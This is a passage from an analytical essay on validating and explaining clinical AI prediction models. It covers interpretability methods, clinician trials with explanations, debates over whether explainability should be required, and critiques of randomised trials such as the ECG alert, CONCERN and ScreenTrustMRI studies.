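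*Mammo-SAE*, a 2025 study, applies this to Mammo-CLIP, a model trained on mammograms and their accompanying reports. The entries most closely tied to masses and suspicious calcifications often responded at the actual locations of those findings. The analysis also revealed confounding factors that influenced the model's decisions, which is probably the more useful result for a committee.

The names people give these entries are hypotheses, because someone who looks at the 20 images that most strongly trigger an entry will usually find something they have in common. In a fair test, radiologists use the name to predict which new images will trigger the entry, and researchers then set the entry to zero to see whether the predicted risk changes. The autoencoder also loses some information when it reconstructs the numbers, and that information may matter to the prediction.

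### From an unnamed signal to a visible one

The best example of carrying out this whole process comes from ophthalmology. Neural networks can identify a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, and ophthalmologists did not know how. Sex is easy to look up, so it is a good subject for testing the method.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used explanation tools only to get ideas. Their preprint, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, describes the steps. They adapted a network using 4,746 retinal photographs, studied which parts of the photographs it seemed to use to tell men from women, and turned their guesses into measurements a program could make. They shortlisted these measurements on 100 new photographs and tested the shortlist on 400 more. In men, the area around the optic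 disc was darker, and the analysis found more branches and nodes.

Using fresh photographs at each stage matters because anyone who measures enough properties of the same images will find a difference by chance. The differences that were still present in the fresh photographs were small, between 0.24 and 0.30 standard deviations. Each alone would give an AUC of about 0.57 or 0.58, so the network must have combined several or used others that nobody has found.

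The researchers then taught the features to 26 ophthalmologists. According to the abstract, reprinted in Bownds (2023), *Using AI to find retinal biomarkers for patient sex*, the ophthalmologists had guessed at chance level before, no better than 31 people without ophthalmology training. Afterwards they improved by 2.63 standard deviations. This shows that people can learn to see a signal they had missed, though it doesn't prove that the network relies on the same features. If someone did this for breast cancer risk, part of what Mirai detects could go into a written rule, which a hospital could add to its list of comparators.

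### What explanations do to clinicians

*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (October 2026) reports a survey of acute-care staff in which 79% agreed that understanding how a program reaches its output increases their trust, but only 47% agreed that such programs are reliable and accurate. More trust helps patients only if the program is right, so whether an explanation helps clinicians reject wrong outputs is a better test of it than whether it increases their trust.

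Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 randomised study in JAMA. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Some cases came with predictions from a sound model and others with predictions from a model deliberately biased, for example, to rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps on the chest X-ray, which for the biased model could highlight areas irrelevant to the diagnosis.

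| Help given | Change in accuracy from a baseline of 73% |
|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 points |
| Sound model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps should have helped the clinicians avoid relying on the biased model, but the clinicians recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost with that model. That gain was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The heat maps could therefore have a useful effect, but the interval excludes a recovery of all 11 points. The clinicians were also answering an online survey, with no patient present and nobody to consult.

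A later study, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), tested a more informative kind of explanation. Ten sonographers estimated the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. The model compares parts of each image with stored examples, called prototypes, and can show which ones it matched. Its predictions reduced the sonographers' errors. Adding the explanations reduced them a little further, but not significantly, and some sonographers did worse with explanations than without. The explanations made participants more confident but had no significant effect on how much they trusted the model or relied on it. Ten people are too few to rule out a real benefit, but more confidence without a clear gain in accuracy is a drawback in a clinic.

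Reviews of the wider literature also report mixed results. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, found that explanations can raise trust, lower it or leave it unchanged. According to the summary in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, clear, short and clinically relevant explanations tend to raise trust, and confusing ones can reduce it. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a 2025 review, found that whether the program was right and what clinicians already thought of such programs influenced them more consistently than explanations did.

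Explanations have also had favourable results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review from June 2026, describes a study that deliberately mixed correct and incorrect recommendations. Clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The review also found that some clinicians relied too much on the program, particularly when an explanation was very reassuring or time was short.

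A hospital that plans to show explanations can run a small version of that study. Its own clinicians judge past cases with and without the explanations. The cases have known outcomes and include a good number that the model got wrong. If clinicians accept the wrong outputs just as often with the explanations, and are more confident in doing so, the hospital should show only the risk.

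## Whether explanation should be a condition of use

A hospital that shows only the risk asks its doctors to act on a number nobody can explain to them. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists disagree about whether that is acceptable. Some think that a model which has passed proper tests needs no explanation. Others want hospitals to use a model people can read wherever one predicts as well, or argue that a physician can't do her duty to a patient without reasons. The question is a practical one. At Massachusetts General Hospital, a deep-learning model processed all 50,000 of the year's screening mammograms and radiologists saw the results, according to Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*. (What the law requires is a separate matter.)

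### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that hospitals should require trial evidence that a model benefits patients, but need not also require an explanation of how it works. He reasoned that medicine already accepts treatments on this basis. Psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without knowing for certain why it works, and doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism. London also thinks that using a less accurate model puts patients at risk. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes him as calling a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless other benefits to patients make up for the lost accuracy.

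The history of medicine gives this argument some support. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, and they could explain why. They believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from coming back, but trials eventually showed that this theory was wrong.

*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) replies that tolerating ignorance about some drugs doesn't make ignorance desirable, and that hospitals don't tolerate it everywhere. For example, only specialists may operate a radiography machine, because it can fail in ways they know how to control. This is a good point, but it supports a weaker requirement than explanation. A radiographer has to know when the machine produces misleading images. Doctors can know the same about an opaque model if somebody has tested it on the patients for whom it might fail.

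Cinà and colleagues also argue that developers need not choose between trials and explanations. Trials are slow and expensive, and many fail, so developers could first use explanations to discard implausible models. This check would catch models like the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk.

But a check for plausibility can also reject a good model. In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) simulated patients and set the causes of kidney disease themselves. Older age raised the risk. Insulin had no effect on it, but diabetes caused both kidney disease and insulin prescriptions. The researchers trained a model only on hospital patients, using age, smoking, high blood pressure and insulin, but not diabetes, as predictors. The model had an AUC of 0.80 and good calibration on 100,000 new simulated patients.

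The SHAP chart for this model correctly describes the patients in that hospital, but it looks wrong to anyone who knows medicine. Older patients get lower risks because they are in the hospital for many reasons other than their kidneys. Insulin matters most because it indicates diabetes when the diagnosis is missing, and smoking hardly matters because blood pressure already provides most of the same information. A reviewer who rejected the model because of the chart would lose accurate predictions. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) argues that people find it hard not to read an explanation as a statement about causes, and may then dismiss a sound model or trust a poor one that confirms their beliefs. It proposes basing trust instead on validation and on studies of how a model affects decisions that doctors and patients make together.

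An odd pattern is therefore a reason to investigate. The patterns for asthma and age both looked wrong, and telling the dangerous one from the harmless one required knowing how the hospital selected and treated its patients.

The comparison with drugs is weaker than the case for trials, because a lithium tablet has the same contents in every hospital, while a model's inputs depend on local scanners and record-keeping. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) points out that researchers often expect a drug's effects in a trial to carry over to ordinary care if the trial included the relevant groups of patients. A model's accuracy, however, can differ between hospitals in the same city. He cites a program for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development, but in Thailand, poor lighting at one hospital made many of the photographs ungradable.

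This difference shows that hospitals need local tests, but not that they need explanations. Explaining the program's reasoning would not have improved the lighting, and the hospital could find the problem by counting the photographs the program rejected. Grote himself says that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work elsewhere, though it can help developers spot problems. In one study he cites, researchers found that programs for detecting Covid-19 on chest X-rays relied on text markers, image edges and the position of patients' shoulders.

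Unlike a drug, a predicted risk also helps patients only if someone acts on it. The equivalent of a drug trial is therefore a trial of what happens to patients when doctors have the model. As Grote notes, London wants this kind of evidence, so a hospital misreads him if it cites him to support a model whose only evidence is a good AUC.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a related position that they call computational reliabilism. A physician may believe a program's results if the program is reliable, and they list four signs of reliability:

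- Its calculations agree with known solutions and its results with real data.
- Its results don't depend on arbitrary features of the model.
- It and the methods behind it have a record of success.
- Experts have judged it sound.

They think transparency isn't enough on its own, because the program that produces an explanation is usually opaque too, and someone has to vouch for it. They are right, but people can test an explaining program without reading it, as they can with heat maps. An explanation can't replace validation of the risk model, because the explanation needs to be validated too.

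Their position isn't entirely consistent, because they say their account does not require transparency but later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. Grote makes a more practical objection, that their formal definition requires only that a reliable program be more likely to give trustworthy results than an unreliable one, so a slight improvement on a bad program could qualify. A committee that adopts this view still has to set its own minimums for calibration and the number of outcome events.

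### Readable models that predict as well

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem by not using opaque models. Her argument depends on the distinction between interpretable and explainable AI, which Boris Babic and colleagues drew in a 2021 paper summarised in HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*. An interpretable model is a transparent function that people can understand. Explainable AI uses a readable function to approximate an opaque model, which still makes the predictions.

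In 2019 Rudin argued that readable approximations of opaque models are unreliable. Suppose the readable function agrees with the opaque model on 95% of patients. For the other 5%, the doctor gets reasons for a prediction the model didn't make. If it agreed on every patient, the hospital could use it instead of the opaque model. Babic and colleagues share her distrust of these explanations and advise health professionals to concentrate on whether a model is safe and effective.

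*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, in the Hastings Center Report, answers that even an approximate explanation can help clinicians understand how a program behaves, make more accurate decisions with it and justify those decisions. Experiments can test this claim, and those with clinicians described earlier found small or uncertain gains.

Rudin's rule for high-stakes decisions, as Hatherley and colleagues report it, puts the burden of proof on the developer. Nobody should use an opaque model unless the developer has shown that no interpretable model can match its accuracy. This would be an unreasonable demand if interpretable models of equal accuracy were rare. Her reason for expecting them to be common involves what statisticians call the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. It contains every model that fits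 the data almost as well as the best one:

R(ε) = all models f for which L(f) ≤ L(best) + ε

L is a model's average error, and ε is a loss of accuracy too small to matter. One can also define the set with AUC. If a hospital doesn't care about an AUC difference of 0.005, Weng and colleagues' regression belongs to the same set as their neural network, whose AUC was 0.004 higher.

A large Rashomon set probably contains at least one readable model, but its size doesn't guarantee this, since a million near-equal models could all be unreadable networks. Two conditions together do guarantee it. First, every model must have a readable model within some distance d, meaning that their predictions differ by no more than d. Second, the Rashomon set must contain at least one model along with every other model within distance d of it. At least one of these models is readable, so the set contains a readable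 model.

Tabular clinical data often comes close to meeting both conditions. Disease depends a good deal on chance, so the data can't show whether a model that gives a patient a 3% risk is better than one that gives her 4%, and many models perform almost equally well. Each input also has a meaning of its own, so a short sum or decision tree can approximate a complicated function. Rudin makes her claim mainly for data of this kind. Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke model that matched the most accurate machine-learning methods and was as easy to read as a conventional score. The many comparisons in which regression did as well as machine learning also support her claim.

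Raw pixels aren't like this, so developers of image models build readable parts into the network instead. Grote discusses a model by Barnett and colleagues that judges whether a lump on a mammogram is malignant by comparing its edge with stored examples. Its training used edges that radiologists had marked. Its AUC was about 0.07 below the radiologists' 0.91. But testing Rudin's argument requires comparing the model with an unrestricted network, and Grote says it is unclear how the model would fare. AsymMirai, which predicts breast cancer risk, is only partly readable and was still less accurate than Mirai.

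A better result comes from outside medicine. BagNets, which Grote also describes, score small patches of a photograph separately and add up the scores, so a user can see what each patch contributed. On a standard collection of everyday photographs, they came close to the best networks. However, they can't take account of interactions between patches, so a mammogram model of this type could compare the two breasts only by adding up evidence from each. Researchers can look for an interpretable mammogram model as good as Mirai, but nobody has shown that one exists.

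Even when a readable model is as accurate as an opaque one, switching to it can change who gets an MRI, because models with the same AUC can pick out different people, as the four British mammogram programs did. Grote also cites research in which people overlooked faults in quite simple interpretable models because they had too much information in front of them, and Carriero and colleagues stress that a transparent model trained on the same data would have learned the same misleading pattern about insulin. Still, if two models are equally accurate, choosing the readable one doesn't leave patients worse off overall, and London's warning about lethal prejudice doesn't apply.

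### What a physician owes the patient

Some critics would object to using a model that physicians can't explain even if no interpretable model performed as well, because a physician has duties that a validation study can't fulfill for her. She has to weigh the model's output against facts it lacks and give the patient reasons.

Durán and Jongsma accept much of this. They hold that reliability justifies believing a result but doesn't by itself justify acting on it. Their example is a program that predicts sepsis in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once to be safe. Another, also to be safe, waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both can accept the prediction and still disagree about which harm to risk, and an explanation of the program wouldn't settle that disagreement.

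Explanation matters more when the physician has to add something she knows to the model's prediction. In Meehl's classic example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but he has just broken his leg. Nobody needs to see inside the formula to know that it should be overruled. Most clinical facts are less clear-cut, because the model's prediction may already reflect them. Suppose a woman has a predicted risk of 6%, and a normal reading by a radiologist halves the odds of cancer. Her risk is about 3.1% if the prediction reflects none of what the radiologist looks for, but still 6% if it already reflects all of it.

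A faithful explanation might show the physician which of these is true. A count of how many past patients with a score of about 6% and a normal reading went on to develop cancer would also show this. The count is more direct and doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation, but it requires enough similar patients. If the woman had radiotherapy to her chest as a child, the hospital may have no one to compare her with. Her physician then needs to know at least what data went into the model and which kinds of patient its developers left out.

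Physicians can meet the duty to give reasons without explaining how a model produced a score. Durán and Jongsma say that the physician should explain what the options would mean for the patient and need not explain the algorithm. Grote thinks general information about how well the model works serves patients better than a computer-generated account of their own score. For example, a physician could explain the offer of a scan by saying that about six in 100 women with the patient's score developed cancer within five years.

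The patient may also ask why her risk is high and what she can do about it. Those are questions about causes, and Carriero and colleagues show that even a transparent model can't be relied on to answer them. A doctor who took the insulin pattern as advice might tell a diabetic patient to stop a drug she needs. A patient who suspects an error has a better case for an explanation. She and her doctor can check whether a record-based model used the right weight or blood sugar, though a model that reads an image has no such list of inputs to check.

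Hatherley and colleagues go further than the argument from duty and claim that a less accurate but interpretable model may sometimes lead to better health. A prediction can help patients only if doctors act on it, and experts often reject an algorithm's advice, especially when they find it opaque or have seen it make a mistake. In an invented example, two models raise the same number of false alarms, but the opaque one flags 20 of 30 cancers and the interpretable one flags 17. If doctors follow up 60% of the opaque model's alerts and 80% of the interpretable model's, they catch 12 cancers with the first and about 14 with the second. The opaque model does better only if doctors follow up its alerts more than 85% as often as the interpretable model's.

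This is possible, but Hatherley and colleagues rely on studies of how people react to algorithms and don't present a trial in which patients did better with the less accurate model. Doctors can also trust a readable model too much. Patients may not share the preference for interpretability. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries whose members were less inclined to put explanation before accuracy in healthcare than in other fields. A hospital should measure how often its own doctors follow each model's alerts before it gives up any accuracy for interpretability.

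### One risk of 6% and two next steps

A model estimates a patient's five-year risk at 6%, and her physician sees nothing unusual. In one version of the case, the risk is of breast cancer and the next step is an MRI; in the other, the risk is of sudden cardiac death and the next step is an implanted defibrillator. The thresholds and counts below are invented.

Suppose the hospital offers an MRI to women whose risk is at least 3%. It searches its archive for women with scores near 6% and normal readings, and finds 400, of whom 24 developed cancer within five years. The 95% interval for their risk is about 4% to 9%, all above the threshold. On London's reasoning, the hospital has grounds to offer the scan, provided that trials support MRIs for women at this level of risk. An explanation would add little. If the model is wrong about this woman, she will have had an unnecessary scan and perhaps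 a biopsy.

Suppose the patient and her cardiologist would accept the defibrillator operation if her risk were at least 5%. The same evidence, 24 events in 400 patients, is no longer enough to decide, because the interval includes risks above and below 5%. The hospital would need about 2,200 patients with scores near 6% to raise the lower end of the interval to 5%. Even the registry of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy described earlier had only 2,698 patients at all levels of risk. Validation alone is unlikely to be precise enough, and a mistake would mean an operation the patient didn't need.

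A readable model is more useful in this version. The cardiologist could calculate a second risk from a formula like the one proposed earlier, which uses the extent of scarring and three other measurements. If the result is also near 6%, she can check the measurements behind it and show them to the patient. If it is 1.5%, the case for surgery depends on something nobody has identified, and she should repeat the scan and look for an error before recommending an operation. But the formula may be wrong instead. If it missed four more deaths per 1,000 patients than the opaque model, with the same number of false alarms, a hospital that insisted on using it alone would leave those four people unprotected.

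Each side should change its answer if certain facts came to light:

| Position | MRI | Defibrillator | What should change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation is enough | Offer it | Wait for a trial or much more data | Local patients with this score have half the predicted risk |
| Prefer a readable model | Offer it if no readable model has matched the opaque one | Start from the readable formula | A fair comparison shows that the formula misses many more deaths |
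| The physician must have reasons | Offer it, and say that the score is the reason | Don't operate on the score alone | Physicians who overrule the score turn out to be wrong |

A hospital can collect its own evidence for the last row by recording each time a physician overrules a score of 6% because she sees nothing unusual, and whether the patient has the event. If about 6% of these patients do, her impression added nothing to the score. If only 2% do, she is noticing something the model doesn't account for, and the hospital should find out what it is.

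## Testing the model in care

An accurate model can save very few lives. Suppose that 100 of a hospital's patients will die this month unless their care changes, and a model flags 60 of them. If doctors read 90% of the alerts and change treatment after half of those, and the change saves one patient in ten, the model saves about three lives (60 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2.7). A better model that flagged 70 would save 3.2, whereas persuading doctors to act on every alert they read would save 5.4. A validation study measures how many of these patients the model flags, but not how often doctors read the alerts, how often they then change treatment, or how often the change saves a patient.

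Even an accurate model may not help patients if it doesn't change the care they receive. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* describes a randomised trial of a program that looks for a weakly pumping heart in the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The natural next step for a flagged patient is an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. In the group with the program, 17.1% of patients had one, compared with 17.3% in the group without it. Death rates were also about equal, at 4.3% and 4.5%. Even among patients whom the program rated as high-risk, neither figure differed significantly between the groups.

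### How a harmful model can look accurate

Doctors may also harm patients by acting on a prediction, without the usual accuracy checks revealing the harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, by van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a medical centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. A model predicts each patient's chance of surviving six months from how fast the tumour is growing, and the centre keeps the treatment for those with the best chance. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws it from the people it was helping.

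A hypothetical example shows the effect on the AUC. Of 200 patients, half have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy doesn't change survival for patients with slow-growing tumours, but doubles it from 20% to 40% for those with fast-growing ones. The model learned from years when every patient had radiotherapy, so it predicts 60% survival for slow-growing tumours and 40% for fast-growing ones.

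| | Everyone treated | Treated only if predicted survival is above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors among 100 with slow tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors among 100 with fast tumours | 40 | 20 |
| Deaths among all 200 | 100 | 120 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

As with the yes/no density rule, the AUC here is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Both are 60% before the change, so the AUC is 0.60. Afterwards, 60 of the 80 survivors have the higher prediction and 80 of the 120 patients who die have the lower one, so the AUC rises to 0.71. This makes the model look better, even though the new policy causes 20 more deaths.

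A calibration check would expose the problem at first, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast tumours and only 20% survive. But a hospital that attributed this to ordinary drift might refit the model to the new data. The refitted model would predict 20%, match the outcomes and seem to confirm that radiotherapy would be wasted on these patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in a setting like this one, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for the treatment decision. For example, the original model would have stayed calibrated if 40% of patients with fast tumours survived with or without radiotherapy, but then withholding it would not have changed their survival rate.

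The proof covers a simple case, in which the model uses a single yes/no feature and either everyone or no one previously received the treatment. In this case, the AUC will stay the same or rise if the hospital reserves the treatment for patients with good predictions and the treatment harms neither group. Hospitals may adopt such a policy because ventilators are scarce or because they want to avoid futile treatment. Doctors use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer for the second reason.

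Most of the models in earlier sections direct extra care to people at high risk, and if that care works, the model can appear to perform worse. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack, and a drug given to the high-risk group reduces its heart attacks from 40 to 20. The AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60, even though the drug prevented 20 heart attacks. A hospital has to compare outcomes for similar patients with and without the model to tell whether it helps or harms them.

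### From a silent trial to a randomised trial

A hospital can work up to that comparison in steps, giving the model more influence over care at each one:

| Step | What it can detect | What it will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Missing or late data, too many alerts, wrong risks in current patients | Anything that depends on how clinicians respond |
| Pilot on a few wards | Alerts that nobody acts on, misunderstandings, overreliance | Changes in deaths and other uncommon outcomes |
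| Staggered rollout | Large benefits or harms across many hospitals | Small effects, and effects mixed up with other changes |
| Randomised trial | Benefit and harm caused by the model | Rare harms, and effects in hospitals unlike those in the trial |

In a silent trial, the model runs on current patients' data, but the people treating them don't see its output. This is the best time to measure calibration, because the model can't yet have affected their outcomes. Throughout 2024, the Duke Institute for Health Innovation ran something close to a silent trial at Duke University's hospitals, checking the output of a model that predicts deterioration within 12 hours. The model went live in May 2025. It draws new data every 20 minutes, so a laboratory result that arrives an hour late is missing from three predictions.

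A silent trial also shows how many alerts staff would receive, which is easy to underestimate. If a model scores 30 patients every hour and 2% of the scores trigger false alarms, the ward gets about 14 a day. Staff who receive that many may start to ignore all alerts, including correct ones.

A pilot shows what staff do with the alerts and what the hospital has to provide besides the model. In the American EAGLE trial of another ECG program, according to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, clinicians got a report with a phone number for questions and an email suggesting an echocardiogram. They got further emails if they neither ordered the scan nor gave a reason for rejecting it. A hospital that buys such a program without the reminders can't count on the same result.

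Overreliance is harder to see than inaction, because it affects patients whom the model didn't flag. Nurses might check a patient less often because her score is low. The pilot should count missed deteriorations among patients with low scores, as well as responses to high scores.

Large health systems often introduce a program at one hospital after another, which allows a comparison without randomisation. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020) used such a rollout to evaluate a system in which nurses at a remote centre reviewed the records of flagged patients and called the hospital's rapid-response team. The researchers compared deaths within 30 days of an alert with deaths among patients who reached the same alert threshold at hospitals that did not yet have the system. The shared threshold makes the patients more alike, but the hospitals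 and dates may still differ. If the health system randomises the order of the hospitals, the rollout becomes a randomised trial at little extra cost.

Few models are tested in care. In *Bridging the validation gap in artificial intelligence in radiology*, Navarro-Ballester (2026) distinguishes technical validity (accuracy on a dataset), workflow validity (whether a tool fits into daily work) and clinical validity (whether it changes decisions or outcomes). He says that most studies assess only technical validity.

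### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose 4% of patients die under usual care and the hospital hopes that a model will reduce this to 3%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.04 and p₂ = 0.03, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0675 / 0.0001, or about 5,300 patients. If the expected benefit is half as large, a fall from 4% to 3.5%, the number rises to about 22,500 because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

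Randomising whole wards instead of individual patients also raises the required sample size. Patients on the same ward share staff and routines, so each additional patient adds less information. Researchers therefore multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of patients per ward and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike patients on the same ward are. With 800 patients per ward and an ICC of only 0.001, the required sample rises from 5,300 to about 9,500.

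A trial can need fewer patients if it runs the model on everyone but randomises only those the model flags. If 20% of flagged patients die and the alert could reduce this to 15%, about 900 patients per arm are enough. But such a trial can't detect harm to patients the model doesn't flag.

### An ECG alert and deaths within 90 days

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested a neural network that estimates a patient's risk of death from an ECG. The trial individually randomised 15,965 patients under the care of 39 physicians at two hospitals in Taiwan. Physicians received a report for each patient in the intervention group, and a warning if the patient's score was above the 95th percentile of a reference population. About 10% of emergency and hospital patients score that high.

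Within 90 days, 3.6% of the intervention group and 4.3% of the control group had died. The hazard ratio, which compares death rates over time, was 0.83 (95% interval 0.70 to 0.99). There was about one fewer death for every 143 patients in the intervention group, or roughly 56 fewer deaths if the groups were of equal size. The benefit was mainly in patients with high-risk ECGs (hazard ratio 0.69), who also received more intensive care than similar patients in the control group. One would expect this if the warnings worked by prompting physicians to act.

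This is strong evidence by the standards of the field. Topol writes in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that he and his colleagues had just reviewed all 88 published randomised trials of medical AI and found none whose primary aim was to reduce deaths.

But the result needs to be replicated. The confidence interval barely excludes zero effect, and a trial would need about 12,100 patients per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. When a smaller trial reaches significance, it tends to overstate the benefit. The figures also imply that the warnings prevented about one death for every 14 issued, which is a surprisingly large effect for a message. The fall in cardiac deaths among high-risk patients, from 2.4% to 0.2%, is even more surprising, but it is probably based on about 19 deaths in one group and two in the other.

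The physicians knew which patients had warnings. This knowledge can't bias a count of deaths, but it could affect decisions about the cause of death. If the same physicians treated both groups, they may have learned from the warnings to recognise similar patients in the control group, which would make the measured benefit too small. The military medical centre behind the network has licensed it to a computer manufacturer, and many of the researchers may profit from its use outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

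No physician could have stated the network's rule. Lin and colleagues later found that, of the patient characteristics they compared, the score was most closely related to age, heart rate and a standard early warning score. It also predicted deaths from cancer and sepsis in the control group. The score therefore seems to measure how ill a patient is in general, and the researchers say they don't fully know how the alert reduced deaths. Patients apparently still benefited, which supports London's argument that trial evidence can justify a tool nobody can explain. No group received warnings that included a reason, so it is unknown whether giving one would have saved more patients.

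### CONCERN and nurses' records

CONCERN is a warning system that deliberately uses care-process signals. A nurse who is worried about a patient may check the patient's blood pressure every two hours when ward policy requires it every six, or may withhold a heart drug because the patient's pulse is unusually slow. Every hour, the model analyzes these records from the past 24 hours and shows a green, yellow or red icon to every nurse and doctor on the patient's team.

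Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomised 74 wards and intensive care units in two American health systems. Half displayed the icon for a year and half didn't. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays and counted only the first serious event in each:

| First event | CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio |
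|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.64 |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.25 |

All three differences were statistically significant, but there was no significant difference in cardiac arrest or readmission. With CONCERN, 0.55% of patients died, compared with 0.95% without it, so NEJM Journal Watch calculates that treating 250 patients with the system prevents one death. That calculation uses unadjusted rates, and the usual-care arm had 12 intensive care units, where patients die more often, while the CONCERN arm had nine. Applying the adjusted hazard ratio to the usual-care rate gives about one death prevented per 300 patients.

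A more serious problem is that the analysis counted only each patient's first event. If a patient went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there, it counted the transfer and not the death. CONCERN led to more transfers, so some deaths may have dropped out of the count without any lives being saved. At the usual-care rates, the CONCERN wards would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers. They had 133 fewer deaths and 58 more transfers. Even if every extra transfer ended in death, that would explain less than half of the drop in deaths. This is a rough check, since it ignores the adjustments and assumes that the system didn't change which other patients were transferred. A count of all hospital deaths, including those after a transfer, would show whether fewer patients died.

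The researchers also excluded patients who received an order not to resuscitate, or to give comfort care only, before any of these events. If a red icon prompted doctors to discuss such an order with a dying patient, and she then received one, she was excluded from the analysis. This would happen more often on the CONCERN wards, so a committee should ask how many patients each arm lost this way.

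Patients often moved between wards in different arms, so the analysis assigned each event to the ward where the patient had spent most of the 12-hour shift in which it occurred. The paper reports an 11.2% reduction in length of stay, but its averages (6.6 and 7.2 days) and its adjusted ratio of 0.914 both imply about 9%.

CONCERN gives its users more of an explanation than the ECG alert. According to the supplement to *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025), clinicians could double-click the icon to see the factors behind a score, such as how often nurses had checked vital signs, and the score's trend over up to 72 hours. A doctor could therefore say that a patient was flagged because her nurses were watching her closely, but not how the model weighed all the factors together. Rossetti and colleagues think this helped doctors accept a nurse's concern before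 the blood pressure or pulse confirmed it. That is plausible, but every CONCERN ward had both the icon and the reasons. Researchers would have to give some wards the icon alone to separate their effects.

The signal may also change once nurses know that a program reads their notes. The original plan therefore allowed for a new version of the model every three months. After an interim check at the first health system, the team decided no update was needed, so the results apply to a single version. The supplement describes automatic checks that the expected volume of data was arriving, which any hospital adopting the system would also need.

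### ScreenTrustMRI and the comparison with density

*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a Swedish study that used a mammogram score to choose women for an MRI after a normal screening result. The score, AISmartDensity, averages three models: one for future risk, one for how easily a tumour could be hidden, and one for signs of existing cancer.

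The program scored 59,354 women and put 4,103 (6.9%) in its top category. Of the 3,821 women invited, 1,315 agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned 663 of them to MRI and the rest to no MRI, and 559 had the scan. Radiologists recalled 95 of these women for further tests and biopsied 71. Thirty-six had cancer, a rate of 64.4 per 1,000 scans (95% interval, 47 to 88).

Salim and colleagues call this nearly four times as efficient as selection by breast density, which found 16.5 cancers per 1,000 scans. The density figure comes from DENSE, an earlier Dutch trial that offered MRI to women aged 50 to 75 with extremely dense breasts. They acknowledge that the lack of a randomised comparison is a key limitation. Chance can't explain the gap, but differences in the women, the scanners and the radiologists might explain part of it. Another MRI study they cite found 22.6 cancers per 1,000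 scans in women at average risk, more than DENSE found in women chosen for their density, so comparing yields across studies is a poor way to judge which selection method is better.

A fair comparison would have been possible in the Swedish population, which included 5,515 women with extremely dense breasts, only 682 of whom were also in the top category for the score. Offering MRI to a random sample of the other 4,833 would have shown which cancers are found by selecting women by density but missed by selecting them by score. The 2026 study of Mirai and density compared both methods in the same women, but AJMC reports that it was retrospective, so it can't show what an MRI would have found.

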